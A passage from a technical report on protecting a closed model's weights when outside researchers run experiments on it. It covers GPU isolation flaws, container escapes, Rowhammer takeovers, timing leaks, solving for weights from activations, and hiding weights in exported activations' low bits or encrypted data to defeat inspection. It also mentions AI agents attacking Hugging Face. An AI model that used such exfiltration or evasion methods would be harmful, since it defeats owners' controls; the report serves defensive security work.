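Persistence probably matters as much as skill. Forlini reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face and that most of them failed, but the agents lost very little by failing. The risk grows with the number of attempts much as it does with the number of accounts. If each route into a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a person who tries 100 routes gets in about 10% of the time, and equally skilled agents that try 3,000 get in about 95% of the time. These figures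 are also just an illustration, since in many of the 17,600 actions the agents were only looking around, but they suggest that agents may get past a barrier in a weekend even if human experts have tested it for a few weeks without getting through.

Defenders can use the same tools. Hugging Face first noticed the break-in with the help of AI, then used AI agents to reconstruct it from the logs in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A research host could have agents attack its sandbox before any visitor arrives and after every software update. If these agents find flaws faster than outsiders do, easier searching could leave the host safer than before.

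A host of closed weights has less room for error than these platforms. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, and SAP and Google could take weeks or months over repairs without any known harm to customers. A host whose weights were stolen in that time could not undo the theft. If a host relies on one container system or network filter, it should assume that somebody will find a flaw in it, and put a second barrier behind it that runs on different software. The host also needs time to react, because a terabyte of weights takes only about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Even an alarm that reaches someone within minutes may come too late unless the host limits the transfer speed.

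## User-written GPU kernels and isolation on shared graphics processors

A kernel is a program that runs directly on a GPU. The main program runs on an ordinary processor and launches kernels one after another, each for one step of the model's arithmetic. Gu, Levine and colleagues counted about 19,000 launches in a single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model (*Behind Bars*, 2026). Most researchers never write a kernel, because PyTorch supplies a ready-made one for nearly every operation. Those who write their own usually want more speed or access to data that the ready-made kernels discard.

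Both reasons apply to attention. For each token, attention scores how strongly to draw on every earlier token, and each layer has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel. A text of 32,768 tokens has about a billion pairs of tokens, so a full table of scores for one head takes up about 2 gigabytes. Fast attention kernels never store this table. They compute the scores in small blocks in the GPU's on-chip memory and keep only the end result, so a hook can't capture the scores. A researcher who wants to know how strongly each token draws on the first one can write a kernel that records only those scores, which stores 32,768 numbers instead of a billion.

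Combining several steps in one kernel, called fusing, also helps with probes and sparse autoencoders. A fused kernel can apply a probe while the activations are still on the chip and write out one score per token instead of thousands of numbers. A kernel for a sparse autoencoder can skip the features that are zero, which is nearly all of them. New attention methods often need their own kernels because a version built from PyTorch's standard operations may be too slow to test on long texts.

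### What a kernel can reach

On NVIDIA's GPUs, each process (a running program) has its own set of memory addresses. When a kernel reads an address, the GPU's memory hardware looks it up in the process's page tables, which translate addresses into physical memory locations. The GPU driver, a privileged program on the host's main processor, sets up these tables. A kernel normally can't read another process's data because the page tables it uses don't map any address to that data.

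Nothing comparable separates kernels within one process. If the host launches a visitor's kernel from the process that holds the model, that kernel uses the same page tables as the model's own kernels, which must read the weights. It can therefore read every weight on that GPU without exploiting any flaw. Marking the weights read-only in the page tables would at best stop the kernel from changing them, not from copying them. An H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, can read all 80 gigabytes of its memory in well under a tenth of a second. The kernel can't open a file or a network connection, so a thief would still have to hide the weights in the experiment's results.

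Custom kernels also undo the main advantage of NNsight's original design, in which the server checked each named operation against a list. A compiled kernel is a block of machine instructions in NVIDIA's proprietary format. The host could ask for the source code instead, but kernels calculate many of their memory addresses as they run, so a reviewer can't always tell from the source what a kernel will read.

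The host can run the visitor's kernels in a separate process and share only a block of memory that contains activations. The security of the weights then depends on the page tables, the container software and the memory chips, and researchers have bypassed each of these protections on at least some hardware.

### Leftover data and container escapes

Kernels from different programs take turns using small areas of fast scratch memory on the GPU chip. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found that many GPUs, including some from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, did not clear this memory between programs. Their kernel read the memory without first writing to it and recovered enough data to reveal a language model's answers to another user. NVIDIA's current chips did not have the flaw, although earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA chips. Matrix multiplication copies blocks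 of weights into the same scratch memory, so a GPU with this flaw could presumably also leak fragments of a closed model.

Container escapes are more dangerous because they can expose the whole machine. A container needs extra software to use a GPU, usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, and part of the toolkit runs outside the container with administrator rights. Ben Sasson's escape at Replicate relied on a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, so an attacker could change it in between. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned that an attacker could reach the host's files this way. NVIDIA released a patch in September 2024, but Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reported that it didn't fully fix the flaw.

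Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* (July 2025) describes another escape, CVE-2025-23266. A setup program with administrator rights accepted settings from the customer's container image, so a three-line build file was enough to take over the machine. NVIDIA published a fix 59 days after it received the report. Another check-then-use flaw turned up in 2026, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists all versions up to 1.19.0 as affected.

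None of these flaws depends on the GPU model, and a visitor doesn't need to write a kernel to exploit them. The 2025 attack arrived inside the container image, so a host that built every image itself and accepted only kernels and scripts from visitors would have blocked it. Wiz still recommends a stronger barrier, such as virtualization, in addition to the container.

### Bit flips, from tampering to takeover

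A GPU's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a row of cells. Reading one row many times in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker can use it to change data that their program has no permission to access. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) first showed this on an NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000, and used it to ruin the accuracy of AI models in the card's memory. A single flip can do a lot of damage because, in a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies a small weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

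Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUBreach* that an attacker can steal a model, not just damage it. The page tables that keep processes apart are stored in GPU memory. By flipping a bit in their own page table, the researchers gained control over which memory their addresses pointed to, and could then read and write anything on the GPU. Starting from an ordinary user's kernel on an A6000, they copied about 16 gigabytes of weights from another user's language model in roughly a minute and a half. At that speed, copying the contents of an 80-gigabyte GPU would take seven or eight minutes.

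The same access allowed tampering that is harder to detect than changes to the weights. The researchers altered one instruction in the GPU's copy of NVIDIA's matrix library, and the accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while running time changed by less than 7%. Regular checks of the weights would not have revealed the tampering. Any visitor would notice accuracy that low, but a subtler change could spoil a lot of research before anyone became suspicious.

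Finally, Lin, Yan and colleagues gained full administrator rights on the host computer by forging messages from the GPU that the GPU driver trusts. The attack worked even with an active IOMMU, the standard hardware barrier that limits which parts of the computer's memory a GPU can reach.

GPUBreach only worked with error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so the GPU can repair small errors. On cards like the A6000, it takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Two cloud providers were renting out such cards with ECC off by default.

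Within months, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got past ECC as well. ECC on these cards probably works on 16 bytes at a time, correcting one flipped bit and detecting two, but with three it may "correct" the wrong bit and let the corrupted data through. GPUThor hammers the important rows much harder than earlier attacks and produced up to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer. With flips that frequent, some land close together. In samples of memory from four card models with ECC off, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips. On an A6000 with ECC on, they spent four days looking for usable flips, then took control of the GPU's memory in less than two minutes and went on to gain administrator rights on the host. The card had no other users, which makes memory more predictable, so the attack would probably be harder on a busy shared GPU.

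All the cards in these takeovers are workstation models, although some clouds rent them out. Lin, Qu and colleagues found no bit flips on the A10, L4, L40 and A30, which are built for data centres. The A30 uses HBM, the stacked memory found in the large GPUs that would hold a closed model. They tested only one gigabyte of memory on each GPU, with patterns developed on other cards, so the results don't prove that these GPUs are immune. Lin, Yan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's security notice suggests several generations may be affected, including Hopper (the H100's) and its successor, Blackwell.

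### Timing leaks between partitions and linked GPUs

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can divide a large data-centre GPU into as many as seven partitions. Each partition has its own processors, cache and memory channels, and NVIDIA presents the partitions as securely isolated. Researchers have learned things about the work in a neighbouring partition by measuring small delays, but they have not broken into one partition from another.

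Gu and colleagues found that launching a kernel in one partition of an H100 slightly slowed certain memory reads in the others. About 94% of the time, they could tell from these delays which of 20 language models a neighbour was running. They could also count the tokens in its answer fairly precisely. For GPT-Neo, their count was exact in 97% of cases, though only if the neighbour handled one prompt at a time. The attack also worked on the newer H200. It failed on the older A30 and A100, where kernel launches had no such effect, but two cooperating programs could still signal to each other across partitions.

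*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports other leaks in the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with a main processor. The chip counts how often the GPU reads each region of the main processor's memory, and moves busy regions closer to the GPU. All partitions share these counters and the driver that responds to them. Through these, two cooperating programs in separate partitions could exchange about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. A spy could also estimate how many tokens a neighbour's model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

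NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but didn't consider them a security issue. It argued that the leaks are coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, its fast connection between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require the victim and attacker to share that connection.

Information can also leak between separate GPUs. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) studied attacks between GPUs in the same machine and suggested MIG as a promising defence, although the older machines they focused on didn't have it. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) sent more than 70,000 bits per second between two GPUs by measuring delays on NVLink. They also found a leak between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud and used it to identify which 3D character another customer's GPUs were drawing.

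These rates are far too low for stealing a large model. A terabyte would take about three and a half years at 70,000 bits per second and about 30 years at 8,500. The programs at both ends also have to cooperate, so one of them would already need access to the weights. But even the lower rate is enough to steal small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would take a fraction of a second, and a 10-megabyte adapter that a visitor had trained would take under three hours.

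The spying results are also less serious for a research host than they sound. If all visitors study the same model, a spy learns nothing by identifying it, and a neighbour's token counts rarely reveal much about unpublished findings. NVIDIA's position seems reasonable for this use, as long as the host doesn't treat MIG as a guarantee that nothing can pass between visitors.

The evidence for different GPUs looks like this:

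| GPU | Bit flips | Leaks between MIG partitions |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | Yes | No MIG |
| RTX A6000 | Yes, with full takeover even with ECC | No MIG |
| A10, L4, L40 | None found | No MIG |
| A30 | None found | Signals between cooperating programs |
| A100 | None demonstrated | Signals between cooperating programs |
| H100, H200 | None demonstrated | Spying on which model runs and how much it writes |
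| GH200 | None demonstrated | Spying, and faster signals |

So far, a thief who wanted weights from an H100 or H200 would do better to look for another flaw in the container software than to try any of the hardware attacks.

### Putting visitors' kernels on a separate GPU

Hosts could give every visitor whole GPUs with a private copy of the model, but that is expensive and doesn't protect the weights from theft if the visitor's kernels run in the model's process.

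The money would be better spent giving each visitor a GPU that holds no weights and sending it activations from one shared copy of the model. For the model with 530 billion weights, ten visitors would then need 24 GPUs (14 for the model and one for each visitor) instead of the 140 needed for ten separate copies. Anyone who took over a visitor's GPU would find only that visitor's data on it. A thief could still try to work out the weights from the activations, but the visitor's kernel would no longer run on the GPUs that hold the weights.

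The separation slows a run less than one might expect. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, has 126 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 numbers per token, so a 2,000-token prompt produces about 66 megabytes per layer. A current PCIe connection, the standard link inside a server, can carry this in about a millisecond. Sending every layer's activations to the visitor's GPU and back would add roughly a quarter of a second to the run, plus some waiting at each layer.

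Experiments that only read activations are barely slowed, because the model can keep running while the data transfers. A billion tokens from one layer, enough to train a useful sparse autoencoder, would take only about nine minutes to transfer. Steering and patching are slower because the model has to wait for the altered activations, and has to wait again for each token it generates. Researchers could also test a new attention method this way, since the core of attention combines activations and doesn't use the weights directly. But the delays would make it hard to measure the new kernel's speed, and speed is often the reason for writing one. A kernel that fuses its own work with a multiplication by the weights couldn't run there.

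The visitor's GPU should preferably be assigned to a virtual machine with its own operating system and GPU driver. The last step of GPUBreach attacks the driver, so it would probably give the visitor control of only their own virtual machine. Kernels run at close to full speed in a virtual machine with a dedicated GPU. However, the visitor's process can no longer share a block of memory with the model's, so the host needs a trusted program to copy activations across, which adds some delay. Because of the leaks described in *NVBleed*, the host should also keep visitors' GPUs off the NVLink connections that the model uses.

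MIG can make this cheaper by dividing one GPU among several visitors. A seventh of an H100 has only about 10 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for probes and small autoencoders but not for many larger experiments. Putting the model in one partition and a visitor in another makes less sense. A large model needs fast direct links between its GPUs, which MIG normally rules out. Lin, Yan and colleagues also list it as unknown whether their takeover would work with MIG on or in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which runs GPU work in a hardware-isolated environment.

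### Filters, error correction and clearing memory

Hosts that can't afford separate virtual machines can use gVisor, which Ben Sasson suggests as a safer kind of container. gVisor sits between a program and the operating-system kernel and passes only permitted requests to the GPU driver, so a visitor's code can't reach many of the driver's flaws. gVisor has little effect on speed once a GPU kernel is running, so experiments inside the forward pass (the model's run from input to output) should work much as before.

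But gVisor doesn't examine what the kernel does on the GPU, so it wouldn't stop a Rowhammer attack, which consists of ordinary memory reads, or a program that measures delays. A host could block GPUBreach by switching off unified memory, which moves data automatically between the GPU and the main processor, but some legitimate programs need unified memory too.

Hosts should keep ECC on despite GPUThor, because an attacker then needs rarer combinations of bit flips and failed attempts leave traces. About once an hour, hammering the A6000 caused an error that ECC could detect but not correct, which made the GPU unusable until a reset. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can often confine such an error to the program that triggered it. Administrators can also watch the count of corrected errors, but Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The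 weak memory cells differ between GPUs, so a host could move each visitor to a randomly chosen GPU every few hours, which would waste most of an attacker's four days of preparation. These measures don't interfere with access to activations, apart from ECC's modest slowdown.

Clearing memory between jobs adds even less overhead. A large GPU can overwrite all its memory in a fraction of a second, and the host needs to clear only the visitor's part, so the weights can stay loaded. This removes the kind of leftover data that Sorensen and Khlaaf found, but it can't protect a model that is in memory while the visitor's kernel runs.

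### Kernels that could run beside the weights

Some experiments need to run at full speed in the model's own process, so the host would have to control what their kernels can do. The simplest way is to offer a library of vetted kernels, such as one that applies a probe during the forward pass and one that adds up attention scores by position. Visitors choose the kernel and its settings. They lose no speed, but they can't try a method the host hasn't programmed yet, and waiting weeks for a new kernel would be frustrating because researchers often change their minds after seeing the first results.

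A restricted language would give researchers more freedom. PyTorch's FlexAttention already offers something close to this for attention. The researcher writes a short function that changes each attention score, and a compiler builds it into a fast kernel. The host could design a language whose functions receive only particular activations and cannot form their own memory addresses. The host could also block access to the GPU's clock, which would make delays much harder to measure. Triton, a popular Python-like language for writing kernels, would not be safe enough as it stands because it lets programmers calculate addresses freely.

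FlexAttention was designed to make attention research easier, not to contain hostile code. A host would have to verify that the compiler puts bounds checks on every read and write, because one missing check could expose the weights. It would also need to monitor what the permitted functions return, because a visitor could give cleverly chosen inputs even to a kernel that has no access to memory addresses. However, the compiler would be far smaller than the driver and container software combined, and the host could have it thoroughly tested before the first visitor arrived.

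## Recovering weights from exported activations

A visitor can sometimes steal weights without running code near them. A model's outputs depend on its weights, so the outputs carry information about the weights, sometimes enough to work out their exact values. In early 2024, two teams did this to commercial language models through the ordinary customer interfaces.

### The last layer of a commercial model

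Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, went after the last step of the computation. When a model has processed a prompt, it has a hidden vector $x$ for the last token, which is the residual stream after some rescaling. It multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wx$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, which the model turns into a probability for each possible next token. The number of tokens in the vocabulary is normally much larger than the model's width, which is the number of entries in the vector. For example, the 65-billion-weight version of the original LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192.

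An attacker can find the width from this mismatch. In a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, each output is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane because each is a mixture of the same two columns of $W$. An attacker who collects enough outputs can detect the plane and conclude that the width is 2. In a real model, once the attacker has as many independent outputs as the width, every further output is a mixture of earlier ones. The number of independent outputs is called the rank. When Carlini and colleagues sent random prompts to Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the rank stopped rising at about 2,048.

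The same outputs also reveal the matrix, with one ambiguity. If $G$ is any invertible square matrix, then

$$(WG)(G^{-1}x) = Wx$$

so $WG$ gives the same outputs as $W$ if the hidden vectors change to match. The attacker ends up with some version of $WG$, whose columns are mixtures of the true ones.

Commercial interfaces didn't show all the logits. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token. They then subtracted the bias to get the four logits relative to the reference token's. They repeated this across the vocabulary.

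With OpenAI's permission, Carlini et al. (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found the width of OpenAI's ada model (1,024) for about $1 and that of babbage (2,048) for about $2. Extracting the full output matrices cost $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting those models' matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and didn't do it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

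The output matrix is a small part of a large model, about 0.5% of the weights in Llama 3.1 405B. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in losing it, but they had still taken exact weights that the model's owner kept secret.

### What providers changed, and what still leaks

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, though Carlini and colleagues don't say exactly what each company did. Their own suggestions included refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack ten times as expensive. They also suggested replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would prevent the attack but also some legitimate uses.

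Interfaces still return token probabilities, usually for no more than 20 tokens, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface lets customers apply a bias to tokens and see the log-probability of the top token. A customer can then work out any other token's log-probability by finding the smallest bias that makes it the top token.

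*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a way to recover exact logits from only the model's choices of token. In theory, these choices reveal only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change which token is chosen. Chen and Gong used rounding errors to find that number. The gap between adjacent numbers that a computer can store doubles at each power of two, so a tiny bias added to a logit can change which of two tokens the model chooses when the logits are just below 32, but is lost to rounding when they are just above it. If the logits lie in a known range and stay the same when the customer repeats a prompt, at most 52 queries give the exact logits of two tokens. An extended version succeeded on all 128 test inputs to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in each of three common programs for running models.

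In a separate experiment, they recovered the whole 512-by-64 output matrix of a small trained model, up to the ambiguity $G$. Subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias stopped the leak in their tests. A research host would probably not have thought of that precaution, and visitors would see far more than which token the model chose.

### Solving for a linear layer

Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond one layer, because the steps between layers are not linear. They also explain that earlier attacks, which had recovered small networks completely, don't work on language models, partly because those attacks need to change the input by tiny amounts and customers can enter only whole tokens. A research host removes this obstacle if it lets visitors overwrite activations. It may also let them see the inputs and outputs of each matrix,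 which makes the mathematics much simpler.

Most of a transformer's weights are in linear layers, which compute $y = Wx$ like the output step. Suppose that one row of $W$ holds two unknown weights. If the input (1, 1) gives 5 and the input (1, −1) gives 1, the weights add up to 5 and differ by 1, so they are 3 and 2. A layer with $n$ inputs needs $n$ independent pairs of input and output. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the outputs as the columns of $Y$,

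$$Y = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

The ambiguity $G$ disappears because the visitor knows the inputs.

Each token that passes through the model gives one input-output pair for every linear layer. The widest input in Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 entries, so a text of about 53,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, could in principle provide enough pairs to determine the weights of every linear layer. The inputs and outputs would take up about 3.5 terabytes, a little over four times the size of the weights. In practice the visitor would need more text, because real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and rounding errors obscure the small variations.

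A visitor who can also set the input doesn't have this problem. If $x$ is a unit vector, with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the output is column $j$ of $W$. The visitor can send many unit vectors in one prompt by giving each token a different one. For a layer with 16,384 inputs, a prompt of 16,384 tokens returns the whole matrix.

The three-neuron experiment on Llama 3.1 8B already comes close to recovering weights from activations. If a visitor changes a single neuron's activation and saves the layer's contribution with and without the change, the difference between the two contributions, divided by the change in activation, is that neuron's column of weights. No operation in the request would refer to weights, so removing parameter access from a list of permitted operations would not block it.

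Gradients are as revealing as activations, because the gradient of one output of a linear layer with respect to its input is one row of $W$. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) calls its results "assisted extraction" because several stages of its attack use gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers, which ordinary customers could not get. Visiting researchers would routinely request gradients and activations.

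In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved such equations for small, real language models. They studied services in which the customer's computer does the nonlinear steps, and so must see activations, while the linear steps stay encrypted. To protect the weights, these services shuffle the entries of each activation vector into a new random order every time. A vector with 100 entries has about $10^{157}$ possible orders, so the shuffling had seemed safe.

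The researchers sent the same prompt repeatedly. Rounding in the encrypted calculation made each result slightly different, but entries that belonged together stayed close enough in value for the researchers to match more than 97% of them correctly. They then solved for the weights of Pythia-70m and GPT-2, at an estimated cost of less than $1 per model.

The copies contained errors, which the researchers measured with perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-2 scored 21.1 and its stolen copy 47.9, but at most six minutes of further training brought the copy down to 21.2. Pythia-70m scored 31.8 and its copy 44.5, which fell to 32.4 after training. A thief therefore doesn't need to recover every weight exactly. Li and colleagues expect copies to become less accurate as models grow, and their larger model was harder to copy. But they could only use nearly identical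 inputs, which make the equations hard to solve accurately. A visitor with ordinary activations from varied text would have a better starting point.

### When visitors see only the residual stream

A host can make the calculation much harder by showing visitors only the residual stream between layers. Attention and the feed-forward part add nonlinear functions of their input to the stream, because attention uses exponentials to weigh the tokens and the feed-forward part applies a nonlinear function between its matrices. The visitor never sees both the input and the output of a single matrix, so they can't solve for its weights with linear equations.

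The output matrix is an exception. A visitor with both the logits $z$ and the final residual stream $x$ can solve for $W$ directly, so the host should withhold one of them or limit how many examples it gives out.

For the other layers, an attacker has to choose the inputs cleverly. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, proved that an attacker can recover all the heads in an attention layer even if each query returns a single number that mixes their contributions. The method varies how many copies of a token appear in the input, which affects each head differently. For $H$ heads and width $d$ it needs

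$$4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$$

queries, or about 2.1 million for 8 heads and a width of 256. The proof assumes that the outputs are exact, without any rounding.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete layer, including both its attention and feed-forward parts. Their attacker chooses the vectors that enter the layer and sees only the last token's output vector. The first queries keep attention simple, for example by ending in a vector of zeros, which makes every head draw equally on all tokens. From the results, the attacker works out the combined effect of the heads, then the feed-forward weights. With those weights, the attacker can calculate what attention must have produced in other queries and separate the heads. Finally, the attacker adjusts all the estimates together to fit the recorded outputs.

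The attack succeeded in all 72 runs. Copying the largest layer, which had about a million weights, took 268,088 queries in BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%. A visitor who can patch the residual stream before a layer and read it afterwards has almost exactly the access this attack requires.

These attacks are still some way from working on large trained models. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on layers with random weights and no information about token order, and they leave trained models and stacks of layers to future work. Their formulas suggest that, even if the method worked at that scale, recovering one layer of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 100 million queries. Those queries would return 3.3 terabytes, about 500 times the size of the layer's weights. They also describe an attack that Xiaoen Lin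 and others developed around the same time, which recovers several layers at once and accounts for token order. But it has worked only on small synthetic models whose outputs were calculated with 128-bit numbers, far more precise than anything a host would return.

None of these attacks recovers a whole large model from its residual stream, and all of them require the attacker to choose the inputs. A visitor who can only read activations from ordinary text could still make an approximate copy by training new layers to imitate the original ones. It is unclear how much data or computing power a good copy of a large model would take.

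A host shouldn't rely on weight recovery staying difficult for long. In less than three years, published attacks have gone from recovering one matrix to recovering a complete layer. Zheng and colleagues used language models to help with derivations, proofs and code, so the next improvements may come faster.

### How much data ordinary research exports

Limits on the size of exports seem an obvious safeguard for something as large as a model's weights, but activations take up even more space. At two bytes per number, one token's residual stream across all the layers of Llama 3.1 405B comes to

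$$126 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \approx 4.1 \text{ megabytes}$$

The weights come to 810 gigabytes, as much as the activations for about 196,000 tokens. Some typical exports compare with the weights as follows:

| Exported activations | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one token from each of 10,000 prompts | 0.33 GB | 0.04% |
| All layers, one prompt of 2,000 tokens | 8.3 GB | 1% |
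| All layers, 196,000 tokens | 810 GB | Equal |
| One layer, 500 million tokens | 16 TB | 20 times |

The smallest export is enough to train many probes, and the largest is typical of those used to train sparse autoencoders. A host that allowed the largest export could not rely on file size to detect theft, because that export is twenty times the size of the weights. If the host capped each visitor's exports at 1% of the size of the weights, visitors could easily train probes but would have only about 250,000 tokens for training an autoencoder. Under that cap, 100 visitors could still export as many bytes between them as the model contains.

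The size of an export is a poor guide to how much a visitor can calculate from true activations. The 16-terabyte export comes from a single point in the model, so it contains no pairs of input and output for any matrix. But a visitor could solve for the matrix that computes attention queries (the vectors used to find relevant earlier tokens for each token) in one layer with about a gigabyte of that matrix's inputs and outputs. The matrix has 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs. To prevent such calculations, a host has to consider where the activations come from and who chose the inputs.

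### Weights disguised as activations

The size of an export matters much more if the visitor's own code writes it, because the code can copy weights into the file and label them as activations, without solving any equations. The weights can even have the same shape as real activations. In Llama 3.1 405B, the attention-query matrix in one layer is a grid of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers, and so is the residual stream at one layer for a text of 16,384 tokens. Either makes a 537-megabyte file.

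A host that plotted the numbers would probably catch a careless thief, since weights are usually much smaller than activations and have fewer extreme values. But a thief could rescale the weights. A more careful thief could encrypt them, which makes them look like random bits, and use the bits to generate numbers with the same distribution as real activations. Without the key, a host could not use statistical tests to find a pattern in well-encrypted data.

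The thief could also leave the real activations in place and hide the weights in their last bits. In BF16, changing the last bit changes a number by less than 1%, which would hardly affect an autoencoder. The last bits of real activations already look almost random. The export of 500 million tokens contains about 8.2 trillion numbers, so their last bits could hold about a terabyte, which is more than the whole model.

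Inspection works only if the host knows what the exported activations should have been. The host could rerun the prompts with its own code and compare the results, but rounding can differ slightly between GPUs and batch sizes, so the last bits may not match even if the visitor is honest. Rerunning everything would also double the computation.

It's simpler to have the host's code write the files. The visitor names the prompts, layers and tokens, and a program that the visitor can't alter saves the activations. The saved activations are then certain to be real, and saving them this way doesn't make an autoencoder trained on them any worse. This only works if the program runs in a separate process from the visitor's code. A visitor could still use real activations to solve for a weight matrix, so the host still has to restrict which points in the model visitors can read and set.

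### Rounding, noise, projections and averages

Hosts can also round the exported numbers or export fewer of them. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 halves the size of a file. Many probes and autoencoders would probably work about as well with the rounded numbers, although a patching experiment that depends on small differences might suffer. But rounding only halves the space in which a thief could hide disguised weights, so the 500-million-token export would still have room for ten copies of the model.

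Rounding can also make the calculated weights less accurate, but it doesn't always. Li and colleagues sometimes recovered weights more accurately with less precise numbers, because the larger rounding errors made their nearly identical inputs more varied. Zheng and colleagues could still recover their layers in 16-bit formats, but with larger errors than in more precise ones.

Random noise has a similar weakness. If a host adds noise of size $\sigma$ to a layer's outputs, the error in the calculated weights shrinks roughly as

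$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, so a hundred times as much data makes the weights ten times as accurate. Researchers who average over many examples can remove the noise in the same way, while those who study one prompt closely are stuck with it. The host shouldn't add fresh noise each time a visitor repeats a prompt, since the visitor could average it away without any new data.

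Noise also limits how much hidden data each number can carry. By a standard result of information theory, the limit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N_0}\right) \text{ bits}$$

if the noise follows a bell curve, where $S$ is the variance of the signal and $N_0$ that of the noise. Noise a tenth as large as the activations leaves room for about 3.3 bits per number. If the noise is as large as the activations, which would ruin most research, half a bit remains. Over 500 million tokens, that still comes to about 510 gigabytes, well over half the model.

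Exporting fewer values works better. The host can project each activation vector, multiplying it by a fixed matrix that reduces its 16,384 entries to, say, 256 combinations of them. The large export shrinks from 16 terabytes to 256 gigabytes, and a visitor who sees only projected inputs and outputs can't solve for the full weight matrix. The host has to use the same combinations for everyone, because visitors could reconstruct the complete vector from 64 different sets of 256.

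Some research still works well after such a reduction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested how well probes could recover properties of an input that the user's question hadn't asked about. The top 66 to 82 logits retained much of the information in the residual stream, and probes did better than chance with only the top 20. But a projection chosen for one purpose may discard information that another researcher needs. An autoencoder trained on 256 combinations can't find features that the projection has mixed together or removed, and a visitor can't reconstruct a complete activation from a projected one to patch back into the model.

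Exporting only averages of the activations cuts the volume further. A common way to make a steering vector is to average the activations for two sets of prompts, such as honest and deceptive answers, and subtract one average from the other. For one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, the two averages take up about 66 kilobytes, regardless of the number of prompts. But researchers lose the individual cases, which matter if a behaviour is rare or has several causes.

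Averaging alone does not hide the weights. If $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of a linear layer's inputs and outputs, then $\bar{y} = W\bar{x}$, so the averages are another usable input-output pair. A visitor who requests averages over 16,384 different sets of prompts could solve for the attention-query matrix as before. A single request can provide enough information to calculate the matrix if it returns one table of correlations between the layer's inputs and outputs and another of correlations among the inputs. A reviewer might regard both tables as summary statistics.

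The host can count how many independent pairs it has released for each matrix and stop well before the number reaches the width of the input. This limit would not affect most work on single points in the model. Carlini and colleagues considered a similar limit for commercial interfaces and noted that its main difficulty is that one person can spread requests over several accounts. The host would therefore have to keep one shared count for all visitors, and a popular layer could reach the limit while honest researchers were still studying it.

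## Tinker and vLLM-Lens: interfaces with a fixed list of operations

If the host never runs a visitor's program, that program can't copy the weights. With a fixed query interface, the visitor sends only the name of an operation and its inputs, such as a prompt and a layer number, and the host's own code runs the operation. Visitors do all other computation on their own computers. NNsight's original graph also contained no runnable code, but it let visitors combine 217 operations on the server. Tinker, a service for training models, and vLLM-Lens, a tool for reading and changing activations, each offer only a few operations. Both work with open models, so neither has had to keep a model's weights secret.

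### Training a model from a distance

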